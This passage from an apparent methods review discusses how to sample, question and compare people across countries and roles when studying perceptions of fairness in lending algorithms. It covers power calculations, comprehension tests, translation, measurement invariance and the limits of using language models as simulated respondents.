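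Researchers could learn more by adding countries and by measuring the proposed cause in each person. Suppose 45% of French and 30% of American participants choose equal numbers, and researchers also ask all of them whether a fair rule gives each group the same amount. If half of the French and a fifth of the Americans believe this, and 70% of believers and 20% of non-believers choose equal numbers in both countries, the difference in belief accounts for the entire 15-point gap. If French believers still choose equal numbers much more often than American believers, another factor is also affecting their choices.

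Even the first result would not show where the belief came from, or whether people chose the metric because of the belief or stated the belief to justify the metric. Researchers could ask about the belief some weeks before asking about the metrics, so that participants have less reason to make their answers match. They could also compare French speakers in France with those in Belgium or Switzerland, who could answer the same questionnaire but live under different laws. If the preference for equal numbers appears on only one side of the border, law or national politics is a more likely cause than language. People who have moved between countries can also help, as long as researchers record where they grew up as well as where they live. Nakao and colleagues mostly classified participants by country of residence, so a person who grew up in Portugal and had just moved to Sweden would have counted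 as Swedish.

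## Deciding whom to recruit and how many

The lender might ask people about its model to discover what objections they could raise, to estimate how many customers share each objection, or to give the people it refuses a say in what happens next. Luo and colleagues want future samples to be more diverse, but a diverse sample means something different for each purpose, so the lender has to settle its purpose before deciding whom to recruit.

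### What makes a sample diverse

To find the range of views, researchers need people who have different reasons to see the model differently. A small sample can still miss a view by bad luck. If a share $p$ of the population holds a view, the chance that at least one person in a random sample of $n$ holds it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Among 26 people, the number in Luo and colleagues' results, the chance that at least one holds a given view is 94% if 10% of people hold it and 74% if 5% do. Hearing a view once may not be enough to understand it, and the chance that three or more of the 26 hold a view shared by 10% of people is only 49%.

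Purposive sampling can find an unusual view with fewer interviews than random sampling if researchers can guess where the view is concentrated. Suppose 5% of all applicants share an objection, but 30% of older applicants with a past refusal do. Eight interviews with people from that smaller group would have a 94% chance of revealing the objection, while a random sample of all applicants would need 56 people for the same chance. Similarly, the lender refused eight creditworthy people in group B but cannot identify them, because it never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid. If it interviewed 26 of its 200 applicants at random, it would miss all eight about a third of the time. If it instead chose the 26 at random from the 56 people it refused in B, the chance of missing all eight would be under 1%. Such a sample would not show how common any view is among all applicants.

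Estimating how common a view is requires a probability sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. The lender can draw one from its own records. Sampling the general public this way is expensive, so many researchers use quota samples instead, filling a set number of places for each age group and gender. For this purpose, a "diverse" sample is one with the same mix as the population. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, surveyed a nationwide representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany and found that people underestimated how many errors credit-scoring algorithms make and would accept even fewer than they estimated. This fits with the strict thresholds in Luo and colleagues' first study, though it concerns errors in general, not differences between groups. The margin of error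 for a percentage is about two points with a random sample of 3,086 people and about 19 points with a random sample of 26.

Quotas balance a sample only on the features they cover. Sasaki and colleagues set quotas for age and gender, but 86 of their 1,000 American respondents identified as Hispanic or Latino, less than half the share in the US population. One reason may be that the questionnaire was available in English but not in Spanish.

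Giving affected people a say raises a different question, because the lender has to decide who counts as affected and how much weight each group should get. Here are four ways to share out 50 seats on a panel, using the figures for its 200 applicants:

| Seats in proportion to | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 25 | 25 |
| Refused applicants | 22 | 28 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 30 | 20 |
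| Approved applicants who default | 20 | 30 |

Group A has a majority under one rule, and group B has a majority under two others. The lender cannot use statistics to determine which rule is right, so it should choose one before it knows the panel's views, and publish its reasons. It may also need to reserve seats for very small groups, since a group with 2% of the applicants would otherwise have only one member on the panel. Drawing names at random within each group would prevent the lender from inviting only customers who are likely to favour it.

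### How many people a comparison takes

Comparing two groups takes far more people than finding out what each group might think. The number depends on the size of the difference that researchers want to detect and on the study's power, which is the chance of detecting that difference if it exists. If a share $p_1$ of one group and $p_2$ of the other support a fairness metric, each group needs about

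$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power.

| Support in the two groups | Usable answers needed per group |
|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | 91 |
| 35% and 50% | 167 |
| 40% and 50% | 385 |
| 45% and 50% | 1,562 |

A study of three roles in four countries has 12 groups, so it would need about 4,600 usable answers to detect a difference between 40% and 50% in any two of them. Luo and colleagues' method is impractical at that scale, because one researcher working full-time would need about five years to run 4,600 sessions of 110 minutes each. They describe one-to-one sessions as too slow and costly to scale up, and call for online tools that people can use alone.

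Researchers may not need to compare every pair of cells. If they only want to know whether loan officers differ from applicants on average across the four countries, 97 people per cell are enough, because that gives 388 per role. They need the full 385 per cell for narrower comparisons, such as Japanese loan officers with French ones. Testing whether the gap between officers and applicants is 10 points wider in France than in Japan would take even more, about 780 people in each of the four cells, because the comparison combines four uncertain percentages.

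These figures are all for usable answers. In Sasaki and colleagues' survey, only 24% of French respondents passed the comprehension test. At that rate, a single French group would need about 1,600 recruits to yield 385 usable respondents. Covering all four of their countries at each country's pass rate would take about 4,500 recruits for one role and about 13,500 for three. After the test, Sasaki and colleagues had 241 French and 284 American respondents, which gave them only a 63% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 50%, though the differences they found were mostly much larger. Recruiting more people also doesn't reduce the bias from dropping three-quarters of a sample, so spending money on clearer explanations will often achieve more than spending it on extra recruits.

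### Six countries or twenty

Two recent studies took opposite approaches to allocating effort. Both concern attitudes to algorithms in general, not fairness metrics or thresholds, but they show what each approach can achieve.

Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, used nationally representative samples in six countries. Participants chose whether a human or an algorithm should make each of ten decisions, most of which involved serious risks. A strong majority preferred the human in every country. A brief description of the data behind the algorithm reduced that majority by 11 percentage points, while a brief description of the human's expertise increased it by three. Because the samples resemble the national populations, the results can support a claim such as "most people in this country would rather have a human decide".

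*Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (2025) covered 20 countries, including Armenia and Vietnam. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media, so this was a convenience sample, made up of whoever was easy to reach. Of the 3,260 people who took part, 1,921 gave complete answers. Their mean age was 26 and 59.5% were women. They rated how likely they were to trust and recommend algorithms in 12 situations, such as choosing a restaurant or selecting job applicants. The study reports that people who knew more about statistics trusted algorithms more when little was at stake and less when a lot was. This finding concerns differences between individuals, and 1,921 people are plenty for studying those.

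The results for countries are weaker. An average of 96 people per country gives only a 29% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 50%. The numbers were also uneven, and the published standard errors suggest that fewer than 20 people came from Turkey. Armenia was the baseline for all 19 comparisons. On the five-point scale, Turkey's estimate was 0.16 above Armenia's and Britain's was 0.16 below it, but only the British difference was statistically significant. Japan and the United States also scored significantly lower, though only Japan's result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. The researchers point out that all three countries are highly industrialised, but so are Australia, Italy, Spain and Taiwan, which did not differ significantly from Armenia.

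The same 1,921 people would have made five national groups of 384, almost exactly the number needed to compare any two of them. Five samples of that size would give a better estimate of what people in a particular country think than 20 smaller ones.

### More people cannot replace more countries

Twenty countries do have one advantage. Imagine that researchers want to know whether people are more likely to choose equal numbers as a fairness metric if their country, like France, has a law requiring equal numbers of male and female election candidates. They survey $C$ countries, half with such a law, and $n$ people in each. Countries also differ for reasons unrelated to the law, so their true levels of support vary with a standard deviation of $\tau$. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between individuals, the standard error of the law's estimated effect is

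$$\sqrt{\frac{4}{C}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)}$$

A larger $n$ shrinks only the second term in the brackets. With $\tau$ at 8 percentage points and $\sigma$ at 50, the results are:

| Countries | People per country | People in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 385 | 1,540 | 8.4 points |
| 4 | 3,850 | 15,400 | 8.0 points |
| 20 | 77 | 1,540 | 4.4 points |
| 20 | 385 | 7,700 | 3.8 points |

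For a question about what makes countries differ, each country is roughly one observation. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same four countries therefore barely reduces the error, but spreading the original 1,540 people over 20 countries nearly halves it.

Bryan and Jenkins (2015), in *Multilevel Modelling of Country Effects*, tested how the number of countries in a survey affects the accuracy of multilevel models, the standard method for analysing people grouped within countries. They simulated thousands of surveys, each with 1,000 people per country and between five and 100 countries. Estimated effects of individual characteristics, such as age, were mostly accurate even with few countries, but estimated effects of national characteristics were not. With five countries, the models underestimated the variation between countries by 8% for numerical outcomes and by more than 30%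 for yes-or-no outcomes. They also made estimates look more certain than they were, so researchers would too often report a country effect that did not exist. Bryan and Jenkins recommend at least 25 countries for numerical outcomes, such as a fairness threshold, and at least 30 for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone supports a metric, with more for complicated models.

Later simulations showed that better statistical methods largely prevent these false alarms in simple models, even with five countries. But even with correct methods, researchers can conclude little from a few countries. If they correlate one national characteristic with average answers, the correlation has to reach 0.95 to be statistically significant with four countries, 0.81 with six and 0.44 with 20.

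Few fairness researchers could afford to study 25 countries. For studies with fewer, Bryan and Jenkins suggest plotting each country's results, using methods designed for small numbers of countries and examining national institutions in detail. A four-country study can still test whether people with a particular belief choose differently, because that question is about individuals.

### Panels, language and pay

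Most large surveys use online panels, whose members sign up with a company to answer questionnaires. These panels miss people without reliable internet access and people who do not read the survey's language well, some of whom may depend heavily on a lender's decision. Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson (2023) compared panels ranging from widely used commercial ones to a student laboratory sample and found that many well-known behavioural experiments gave different results in different panels. If one company supplies the French participants and another the Japanese, a difference between the panels could look like a difference between the cultures. Using one company everywhere only partly solves this, but researchers who can afford two panels in at least one country can measure how much the choice of panel affects the results.

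Panels also include people who are not lay stakeholders. Of Sasaki and colleagues' 4,000 respondents, 189 had worked or studied in machine learning or data science for at least two years. Researchers can exclude such people with a screening question, as long as it does not reveal which answer qualifies someone for a paid survey.

The choice of languages partly determines who takes part. An English-only survey in India would mostly reach educated people, and a researcher might then conclude that Indians and Britons judge fairness alike. Local research partners can advise on languages and on which groups a foreign team would overlook. They can also reach people who are not online, for example with the paper forms and spoken help that Rasel and colleagues planned in Bangladesh. Partners can also obtain approval from their own ethics committees, as each laboratory did in the 20-country study.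 But partners tend to recruit the people nearest to them, and if one recruits students and another recruits bank customers, the countries' results are no longer comparable. All partners therefore need the same written rules about whom to approach.

Pay affects who can afford to participate. Luo and colleagues gave each person a £15 voucher for about 110 minutes, roughly £8 an hour, which is below the British minimum wage for adults. Students may accept this more readily than someone who has to give up a shift or pay for childcare. Sasaki and colleagues' participants were paid in line with each country's legal wage standards. This is fairer than paying the same sum everywhere, since £15 would be a much larger incentive in Dhaka than in Glasgow.

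### Reaching loan officers and officials

A general panel contains some domain experts. In Sasaki and colleagues' survey, 131 of the 1,000 Chinese respondents and 58 of the 1,000 Japanese respondents had at least two years of work or study in human resources, a field relevant to the hiring scenario. At those rates, a researcher would have to screen about 2,900 people in China and 6,600 in Japan to find 385 such people in each country. Loan officers are rarer, so it is usually more practical to recruit them through banks, trade unions or professional associations.

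Scarce roles need fewer people if the other group is large. With 385 applicants in each of four countries, 54 loan officers per country, or 216 in all, would give 80% power to detect an average difference between 40% and 50%. This calculation assumes that the officers' answers are independent, and colleagues at one bank share training, managers and customers. If $m$ officers come from each bank and their answers have a correlation of $\rho$, the sample is worth as much as an independent one smaller by a factor of

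$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

If the correlation between answers from officers at the same bank is only 0.05, 216 officers from eight banks provide about as much information as 94 independent officers. Four officers from each of 54 banks provide about as much as 188. Recruiting a few people at each of many banks is therefore much better, though it means negotiating with many more employers. Nakao and colleagues' loan officers all came from one Italian bank, so their views may reflect the bank as much as the profession.

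Officials are even harder to recruit in sufficient numbers. A country might have only 60 people who supervise lending models, and even if all 60 took part, the study could not reliably detect a difference of less than about 18 points between officials and applicants, however many applicants it recruited. If the aim is only to describe these 60 officials, interviewing all of them leaves no sampling error. Researchers may do better to interview as many officials as they can and report their reasoning in detail, without testing for a difference between the roles. Officials can introduce researchers to other officials, but these introductions tend to lead to people who think alike, so each chain of introductions should start in a different office.

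Officials and loan officers may also worry about who will read their answers. An official may need permission to take part, may not be allowed to accept payment, and may give the agency's position instead of a personal judgement. Researchers should decide which of the two they want and ask for it explicitly. A bank can let its staff take part during working hours, but it should not see individual answers or choose the participants.

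### Every role in every country

A study that compared French applicants with Japanese officials could not separate the effect of role from that of culture. The safest design is to recruit every role in every country, which also shows whether roles differ in the same way everywhere. If officials are available in only two of four countries, researchers should compare officials with applicants within those two, and use applicants to compare all four. Comparing officials from two countries with applicants from all four would again mix the effects of role and culture.

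Job titles are a poor guide to whether roles match. A loan officer in one country may make the final decision, while one in another only collects documents for a central office. Defining a role by its tasks, for example "approves or refuses consumer loans at least once a week", makes it less likely that differences in judgement between countries come from differences in the job.

### Language models as stand-ins

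Researchers can also ask a language model to answer as, say, a 45-year-old loan officer in Lyon, and repeat this with hundreds of other descriptions. This practice is known as silicon sampling. *Tastes without distinction* (2026) explains the reasoning behind it, which is that models trained on human writing have probably absorbed a lot of information about society. Simulated officials would be cheap, always available and free of conflicts of interest, so the method is most tempting for the roles that are hardest to recruit.

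Some evidence supports simulating participants with a language model. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) describes work by Argyle and colleagues, who gave a model demographic descriptions and reproduced overall patterns in American political surveys. But it also describes evidence that simulated answers can misrepresent how much people vary, both in the population and within subgroups, and can change with the order and labels of the options. An election forecaster might accept too little variation if the average is right, but researchers studying why people disagree about fairness can't, because they need to measure that variation.

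Simulated participants pose a more specific problem for cultural comparisons. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on the European Social Survey. If the same is true of fairness, a simulated French applicant will give whatever answer the model associates with France. Researchers would then find a cultural difference whether or not real French people hold that view, much as if they had given every participant their country's Hofstede score. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) makes the related criticism that the description in the prompt determines too much of the answer. Adding more simulated people would not help, because 385 answers from one model all depend on the same assumptions.

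Better methods may overcome some of these objections. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) generates complete sets of answers that fit together, and *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) uses one survey to predict answers to another. Both approaches look most promising where researchers already have plenty of human answers. Hardly anyone has asked officials to set a fairness threshold, so there is little human data for building or checking a simulation.

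A less ambitious use of simulated respondents is to find faults in a questionnaire before real people see it. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) examines this in a preregistered study, in which the researchers recorded their plans in advance. Mistakes matter less here, because a false warning wastes only a few minutes and pilot interviews can catch a fault that the model misses. On replacing people altogether, the same paper cites a September 2026 Pew Research Center report whose title includes the answer "Not really". Simulation also can't give refused applicants a say, because even a perfect prediction of their views would leave them out of the decision.

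### Interviews in every cell, then a survey

For most teams, it makes sense to interview people before surveying them. Eight interviews in each of the 12 cells makes 96, or about 176 hours if sessions are as long as Luo and colleagues'. If a quarter of the people in a cell hold a view, eight randomly chosen interviewees have a 90% chance of including at least one of them, and choosing participants carefully can improve on that. From the interviews, the team learns which features, metrics and objections to include as options in the survey, and whether people in every cell accept the task. Such interviews would have revealed early on that some participants wanted to judge a model's inputs instead of its decisions.

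A pilot survey comes next, to measure how many people finish and how many understand the questions. It should not be too small. If 24% of 50 people pass, the true rate could be from about 12% to 36%, and the main survey might need from 1,100 to 3,200 recruits per group. If 24% of 200 people pass, the estimate narrows to 1,300 to 2,100 recruits. A very low pass rate is a reason to rewrite the explanations and run the pilot again.

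The main survey can then concentrate on the comparisons that matter most, which the researchers should write down before they see any answers. One affordable version for four countries would be:

| Role | Interviews per country | Usable survey answers per country | What the numbers allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applicants | 8 | 385 | Comparing any two countries |
| Loan officers | 8 | 54 | Comparing officers with applicants, averaged over the countries |
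| Officials | 8, or as many as possible | None | Describing their reasoning, without percentages |

This requires 1,756 usable survey answers instead of 4,620, plus extra officers if several come from the same bank, but researchers can no longer compare loan officers between countries. They should also keep some money for a final round of interviews. If French and Japanese applicants differ by 15 points, interviews with a few people in each country who gave the typical answer and a few who did not will suggest explanations that the next study can test.

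## Asking the question so that answers can be compared

Recruiting 385 loan applicants in each country achieves little if people in Paris and Tokyo understand the question differently. Even within one country, researchers who set different tasks have reached different conclusions about what people consider fair. Anyone comparing roles or cultures therefore needs to know how much of an answer comes from the question rather than the person.

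### Four ways to ask

The lender with 200 applicants could ask about its model in four ways:

| Method | Example | What the lender learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a named metric | "Should the same share of each group get a loan, or the same share of the creditworthy people in each group?" | Which metric the person picks | The person has to understand every option |
| Choosing between models | "Which of these two models is fairer?" | Which results the person prefers | Several metrics can explain one choice |
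| Judging single cases | "Was it fair to refuse this applicant?" | A verdict on one decision | One case cannot reveal a gap between groups |
| Describing fairness in one's own words | "What would make this model fair?" | The person's own criterion | Researchers have to interpret it |

Suppose the lender shows people its current model next to an alternative that is right equally often:

| | Current model, A and B | Alternative, A and B |
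|---|---|---|
| All applicants approved | 56% and 44% | 50% and 50% |
| Creditworthy applicants approved | 80% and 80% | 75% and 88% |
| Other applicants approved | 20% and 20% | 13% and 25% |
| Approved applicants who are creditworthy | 86% and 73% | 90% and 70% |
| Correct decisions | 80% and 80% | 80% and 80% |

Someone who prefers the alternative is probably thinking of demographic parity. Someone who prefers the current model could be following equal opportunity, equalized odds or the outcome test, because it does better on all three, or they could be guessing. Researchers need many pairs of models to tell these explanations apart, while asking directly about metrics would take a minute. But the direct question only works if people understand the metrics, and it leaves out anyone whose idea of fairness is not on the list.

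If a study uses several methods, participants should describe fairness in their own words before they see any metrics, because afterwards they may repeat what they have read.

### Three studies, three favourites

Three early studies show how much the method can affect the result. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) recruited 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. Each worker saw two algorithms' predictions for ten people, colour-coded by race and gender, along with the true outcomes, and picked the algorithm they considered more discriminatory. The software showed each worker up to 20 pairs, using each answer to select the next pair, and calculated which of four metrics best explained the worker's choices. Demographic parity best explained the choices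 of 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario.

Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness*, also had people compare models, but showed them calculated rates in bar charts. Their 502 Mechanical Turk workers each saw two models for granting bail. Each model had equal results for Black and white defendants on one measure and unequal results on another. Between 54% and 57% of workers preferred equal rates of mistaken bail refusals to equal accuracy, while 15% to 18% preferred the reverse. When the unequal rates disadvantaged white defendants, 47% preferred equal rates of mistaken refusals and only 16% preferred equal rates of bail (demographic parity). When they disadvantaged Black defendants, workers showed no significant preference between the two.

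Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019) asked about single cases in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*. In two experiments, 200 and 1,800 Mechanical Turk workers rated the fairness of three ways of dividing $50,000 between two loan applicants with different repayment rates. They generally considered a split in proportion to the repayment rates the fairest. Saxena and colleagues point out that they tested the outcomes each definition allows, not the definitions themselves. An equal split, for example, was compatible with two of the three definitions.

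Culture probably doesn't explain these results, although it might have seemed to if the three teams had worked in different countries. All three used the same recruitment website. Harrison and Saxena accepted only people in the United States, and Srivastava and colleagues compared their participants with the US census. The samples were not identical, since 74% of Srivastava's participants were liberal, but liberals and conservatives in that study made similar choices.

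Differences between the tasks offer better explanations. Srivastava's main experiment did not include equal false positive rates among its four metrics, so the software could not have matched anyone to the metric favoured in Harrison's study. Counting how many people of each colour an algorithm labels as future criminals is also easier than working out its error rates. Srivastava and colleagues checked this by showing 40 other participants a menu with the rates already calculated. Demographic parity still matched 17 of 20 people in the crime scenario, but only 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario, short of the majority the paper describes.

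The wording differed too. Srivastava asked which algorithm was more discriminatory, while Harrison asked about fairness and bias separately. In Harrison's study, 39% of participants rated at least one model as at most somewhat biased and at most somewhat fair. These ratings can be consistent, because a model that wrongly refuses bail to 35% of both groups treats them equally but still makes many mistakes.

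Kleanthous and Kasinidou's participants, who were law students and young legal professionals, preferred an equal split in almost the same loan scenario, but similar wording problems make it hard to compare them with Saxena's participants. Only Saxena's participants saw both repayment rates from the start, which might explain the difference as well as legal training or nationality would.

Researchers who want to compare countries should therefore give everyone the same task, and preferably the same two tasks. If French and Japanese applicants differ both when they choose a metric and when they choose between models, the difference is unlikely to come from one task. Researchers should also let people reject every model, because people may consider a model fair without wanting it used. In eight of Harrison's 12 conditions, participants significantly preferred a human judge to either model. Among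 participants who saw one of the models, 81% considered it mostly or completely fair, but only 44% wanted to use a model instead of a judge.

### What a comprehension test measures

People's choice of a fairness metric means little if they do not understand the options. Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, tested understanding in two online surveys in the United States. They presented each metric as a rule that a manager had to follow and asked nine questions about it. One was whether the rule always allows the manager to make offers only to the most qualified applicants.

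In the first survey, 147 people answered nine questions about demographic parity and got an average of 6.2 right. Seven of the questions had only two options, so someone who guessed would get about half of those right. In the second survey, Saha and colleagues randomly assigned 349 people to one of four rules. The hardest was equal opportunity worded in terms of qualified candidates who do *not* get an offer. People scored 11 percentage points lower on it than on demographic parity, and several could not see why a manager would reject qualified candidates. Researchers could test whether the same metric is easier when worded positively, as the share of qualified candidates who do get an offer. People with a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than those who had not finished high school.

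The nine questions worked better for some rules than for others. Cronbach's alpha measures how strongly the answers to a set of questions correlate, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. In the second survey it was 0.64 for demographic parity but only 0.39 for the hardest rule. Saha and colleagues dropped the weak questions separately for each rule, which left eight for equalized odds and four for the hardest rule. Some of the difference in scores could therefore come from which questions remained. The average score on the remaining questions was 53%, which is not far above guessing. Saha and colleagues chose and evaluated the questions with the same answers, so anyone who reuses the test should check them on new people.

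Asking people whether they understand a rule is not a reliable substitute for testing them. More confident people scored higher in the first survey, but confidence was unrelated to scores in the second. Asking people to explain the rule worked better. In the second survey, those who explained it correctly averaged 83%, compared with 52% for those who explained it incorrectly.

People who understood the rule better also tended to agree with it less. In the first survey, those who disagreed with the rule averaged 7.0 correct answers, and those who agreed averaged 5.5. The pattern was the same in the second survey, but the correlation was only 0.11, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation. This may be because people who understand a rule notice its drawbacks, or because confused people agree out of politeness. In either case, counting everyone's answers could slightly overstate support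 for a metric.

People can also answer wrongly because they apply their own idea of fairness instead of the rule, as the team found some doing when it piloted the survey. In the first survey, 57 of 146 people said they had relied at least partly on their own ideas. They scored much lower than the others and were less likely to explain the rule correctly, so most of them had probably misunderstood the rule rather than simply rejected it.

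### Exclude, teach or report both?

Many researchers leave out people who fail a comprehension test. This removes random answers, but it also changes the sample. Suppose half of a country's applicants are graduates, and 60% of graduates and 30% of non-graduates pass. Suppose also that 50% of graduates and 30% of non-graduates would support equal opportunity once they understood it. Then 40% of all applicants would support it, compared with 43% of those who pass, because two-thirds of those who pass are graduates. Researchers can correct this by giving non-graduates more weight, but only if the non-graduates who passed think like those who failed.

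The rule for excluding participants can matter as much as the test. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) asked 80 people two questions about the background to the task. Fourteen got the first wrong and 13 got the second wrong, but the researchers excluded only the five who got both wrong. Excluding everyone who made a mistake would have removed 22 people, more than a quarter of the sample. Exclusions can also change the findings. In the same study, average fairness ratings fell from 65% among people with the lowest graph-reading scores to 55% among those with the highest, so excluding people who struggled with graphs would have made the public look more critical.

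Better teaching avoids much of this problem. If half of the people who pass choose a metric, and nothing is known about how the others would choose if they understood, the true level of support could be anywhere in these ranges:

| Share who pass | Possible support if everyone had understood |
|---|---|
| 24% | 12% to 88% |
| 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 80% | 40% to 60% |

A worked example, a practice question with feedback and a second attempt could raise the pass rate. Participants in Luo and colleagues' second study scored well after long sessions with a researcher, though most had degrees. But anyone who teaches participants can also influence their opinions.

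Researchers learn most if they teach participants first, then test their understanding, and report results both for everyone and for those who passed. If both sets of results show that French applicants prefer equal numbers, confusion is a less likely explanation. If the preference appears only among those who failed, it may reflect the order of the options more than any view of fairness. Researchers should treat inattention separately from confusion, and can reasonably exclude anyone who types nonsense or ignores a simple instruction.

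### The same facts, shown differently

Van Berkel and colleagues tested whether the way data is presented affects people's judgements. Participants decided whether a model should use certain features, such as age or the loan amount, to predict who would repay a loan or commit another crime. Half saw the data as a scatterplot, a chart with one dot per person, and half read a short text summary of the same data. In the lending scenario, text roughly halved the odds that people would include age and roughly doubled the odds that they would include the loan amount. Researchers who used charts in one country and text in another could easily mistake an effect of the format for a cultural difference.

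Guidance can change answers too. Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) asked 109 science and engineering students in Zurich to judge a fictional American employment agency that used a model to allocate job coaching. About half chose directly from four metrics. The others received ethical guidance in the form of two questions. One was who benefits from a decision: everyone who gets coaching, only those who then find a job, or everyone the model classifies correctly. The other was whether to compare all job seekers or only those who would find a job after coaching. The two answers together determined the person's metric. Subtracting the guided choices from the published totals gives this comparison:

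| Metric | Without guidance (54 people) | With guidance (55) | Expected if guided people clicked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Demographic parity | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| Equal opportunity | 17 | 31 | 28 |
| Equal share who get coaching and find a job | 4 | 10 | 9 |

The two groups clearly chose differently. Kandul and colleagues conclude that the guidance helped people make more informed choices, but the layout of the questions offers a simpler explanation. Three of the six possible pairs of answers led to equal opportunity, and the guided choices are about what random clicking would produce. The researchers also report a significant rise in the last metric, but a standard test on four of 54 against ten of 55 gives a p-value of about 0.09. The guidance did not significantly change how fair people considered the agency's decisions. Before using a guided questionnaire,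 researchers should count how many combinations of answers lead to each metric.

Answers also depend on what participants know about the groups. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 85 participants judged a fictional system for detecting cancer in two racial groups. They preferred equal accuracy when they had no information about group differences, or when separate models for each group were equally accurate. When the separate models differed in accuracy, for example at 88% and 78%, participants tended to see a system that kept the difference as fairer.

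Tong and colleagues wanted to study the effect of different base rates, but decided that showing these directly would confuse people. To interpret a low cancer rate, for example, a participant would have to realise that a useless model that always predicts "no cancer" will usually be right. The researchers used accuracy instead, so the study does not show how people respond to base rates. The options may also have seemed implausible. One offered 88% accuracy for both groups, which helps one group without harming the other, and people who rated it as less fair may have doubted that it was possible. The team recruited partly through a computer science department and data science groups, so many participants may not have been lay stakeholders.

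The lender could test the effect of base rates more directly. It could tell all participants that it approved 56% of group A and 44% of group B, but tell only half of them that 60% of group A and 40% of group B were creditworthy. If those given the creditworthiness figures accept the approval gap more often, any country where people already assume a difference in creditworthiness may also look more tolerant of the gap.

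Researchers can give survey respondents plain statements to agree or disagree with instead of metrics. For *Fairness trade-offs in hiring*, Burda and van Otterloo (2026) wrote 12 statements that correspond to six definitions of fairness. Their 51 respondents broadly supported leaving out sensitive features and having equal error rates, but disagreed about demographic parity when base rates differ. Statements are easier to read than formulas, but people can agree with several that conflict. A loan applicant could want both equal approval rates and equal error rates, which no useful model can provide. Researchers then have to ask which one the applicant would give up.

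### From one country to several

Once a question works in one country, researchers can adapt it for others, starting with the scenario. A $50,000 loan converted at the exchange rate might be a modest business loan in one country and a fortune in another, so it is better to set the amount in months of typical local income. The groups also need local equivalents, such as castes in India. Group labels can affect the answers. Harrison described a model that did not use race but granted bail to white and Black defendants at unequal rates. When the gap disadvantaged white defendants, 81% of participants considered the model fair, compared with 51% when it disadvantaged Black defendants, though this difference was not significant in the team's analysis.

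Neutral labels such as "group A" avoid local associations, but people may then imagine different groups. A survey can include one scenario with neutral labels, identical everywhere, so that answers can be compared, and another with local groups to show how people would judge a case they might meet.

The next step is to translate the question. In team translation, two translators work independently, then meet with a reviewer who knows the subject to settle their differences and record each decision. This catches more errors than back-translation, in which someone translates the text back into the original language. For example, the French word "juste" can mean both "fair" and "correct", so a question about whether a model is "juste" could be translated back as "fair" even though some respondents would take it to be about accuracy. The reviewer also has to make sure that a gap of 10 percentage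 points does not become a gap of 10%.

In a cognitive interview, a researcher asks someone to answer the draft questions and explain what they took each one to mean. Good prompts include "Who did you picture in group B?" and "What would a limit of 10% mean for these applicants?" Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (*Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, 2026) propose that people judge a system against their own, often incomplete, idea of how it works. They have no data yet, but interviewers can easily ask what information people think the lender's model uses. If people in one country assume it uses their religion and people in another do not, the two groups have different models in mind. Researchers need to run interviews in every language, because a question that is clear in English can be misunderstood in Bangla.

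The last step is statistical. Measurement invariance means that a question measures the same thing, on the same scale, in every group compared. Suppose four questions on a seven-point scale all concern how much gaps between groups worry people. If $\eta$ is a person's real level of concern, their answer $x$ to one question in country $g$ is

$$x = \tau_g + \lambda_g\,\eta + \varepsilon$$

where $\lambda_g$ is how much the answer rises with concern, $\tau_g$ is the starting point and $\varepsilon$ is everything else that affects the answer. There are three levels of invariance:

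| Level | What has to be the same in every country | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong together | Whether the idea has the same structure |
| Metric (unrelated to fairness metrics) | That, and $\lambda$ | Relationships, such as whether concern rises with age |
| Scalar | All of that, and $\tau$ | Average levels of concern |

Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 in both France and Japan, but $\tau$ is 0 in France and 1 in Japan. If a French applicant and a Japanese applicant both have a concern of 4, the French applicant will answer 4 and the Japanese applicant will answer 5. Researchers who compared the averages would report that Japanese applicants were more concerned, even if both groups were equally concerned.

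To test for invariance, researchers first fit a statistical model that requires only the same structure in each country. They then require $\lambda$ to be equal across countries, and then $\tau$ as well. If the model fits the answers much worse after one of these steps, that level of invariance does not hold. When one question causes the problem, researchers can let its $\lambda$ or $\tau$ differ between countries and base the comparison on the other questions. The test needs several questions on the same subject, so it cannot check a single question such as "What is your threshold?" It also usually needs a few hundred people per country.

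For right-or-wrong comprehension questions, researchers can compare people with the same total score. If French speakers with six correct answers out of eight get one particular question wrong far more often than Japanese speakers with six, the translation of that question is a likely cause.

### When two people say 10%

People also have response styles, which are habits of answering that have little to do with the subject. Some agree with most statements, some prefer the ends of a scale and others stay near the middle. If one of these habits is more common in one country than another, it can look like a difference in values. Pairs of opposite statements help identify people who agree with everything, and asking people to choose between two models reduces the effect of that habit.

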